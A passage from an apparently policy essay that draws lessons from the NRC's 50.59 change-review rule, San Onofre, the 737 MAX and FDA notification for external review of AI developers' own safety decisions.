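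The official figures can also be too reassuring. A review of 12 years of NRC inspections found 138 findings about 50.59, all of low safety significance, which the former head of the reactor office took as a sign that the system worked. Inspectors check only a small share of the decisions. At the average rate, a site with two reactors makes about 2,850 screenings in three years, and inspectors looked at 15 at San Onofre in 2009. They choose items that seem risky rather than a random sample, so nobody can use the findings to estimate how many of the other decisions were wrong.

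### What carries over to AI

AI developers could easily adopt a list of questions like the NRC's. One might be whether a new model, or the tools it can use, could cause harm in a way that the last outside review did not consider. If so, outsiders would review the model again, even if the staff thought it was safe. The exemption in the EU's Code of Practice already works somewhat like this.

The NRC's rule about methods would be especially useful for AI. Under a similar rule, Anthropic would have needed outsiders to accept its February staff survey before using it in place of its saturated tests of automated research. METR's criticisms of the survey suggest that outside review would have been worthwhile.

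The 737 MAX shows the danger of basing how closely a system is reviewed on how it is labeled. "A modification of an existing system" was a fair description of early MCAS, but it became misleading as Boeing gave the software more power. An AI developer can do the same by calling a release a minor update and then giving the model more tools or more time to work unattended. A review should therefore cover a stated level of access and lapse when the developer exceeds it.

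AI developers could also notify a regulator of every safety question they answered on their own, without waiting for permission. The FDA's proposal shows that such a duty need not delay a product. But notices help only if the regulator's staff read and use them. The NRC's staff rarely used information the agency had, and the FAA's test staff knew something that its engineers needed. An AI regulator short of staff would have to examine a sample of the notices.

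The NRC's numerical thresholds are much harder to copy for AI. Engineers can calculate a radiation dose in rem and compare it with a legal limit, so "10% of the remaining gap" between the two is a definite amount. AI benchmark scores have no such scale, so a rule that allowed only "minimal" increases in risk would give an AI developer far more room to decide what counts as minimal.

Edison also started from a plant whose safety analysis the NRC had already accepted, and 50.59 let it judge only departures from that analysis. Most AI models have no safety analysis that an outside body has accepted. A developer that compares a new model with one assessed only by its own staff is like a utility that licensed its own reactor and then judged changes against that license.

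After the leak, Edison agreed with the NRC on what it would do before restarting the reactors, but neither ran again. No US agency has comparable standing authority over an AI model. San Onofre also had instruments that detected the leak, operators who could stop the reactor, and further barriers against a radiation release, so the mistake cost a lot of money but hurt nobody. An AI developer may not notice someone using its model to plan an attack, and it cannot shut down copies of a model that it has published or that someone has stolen.
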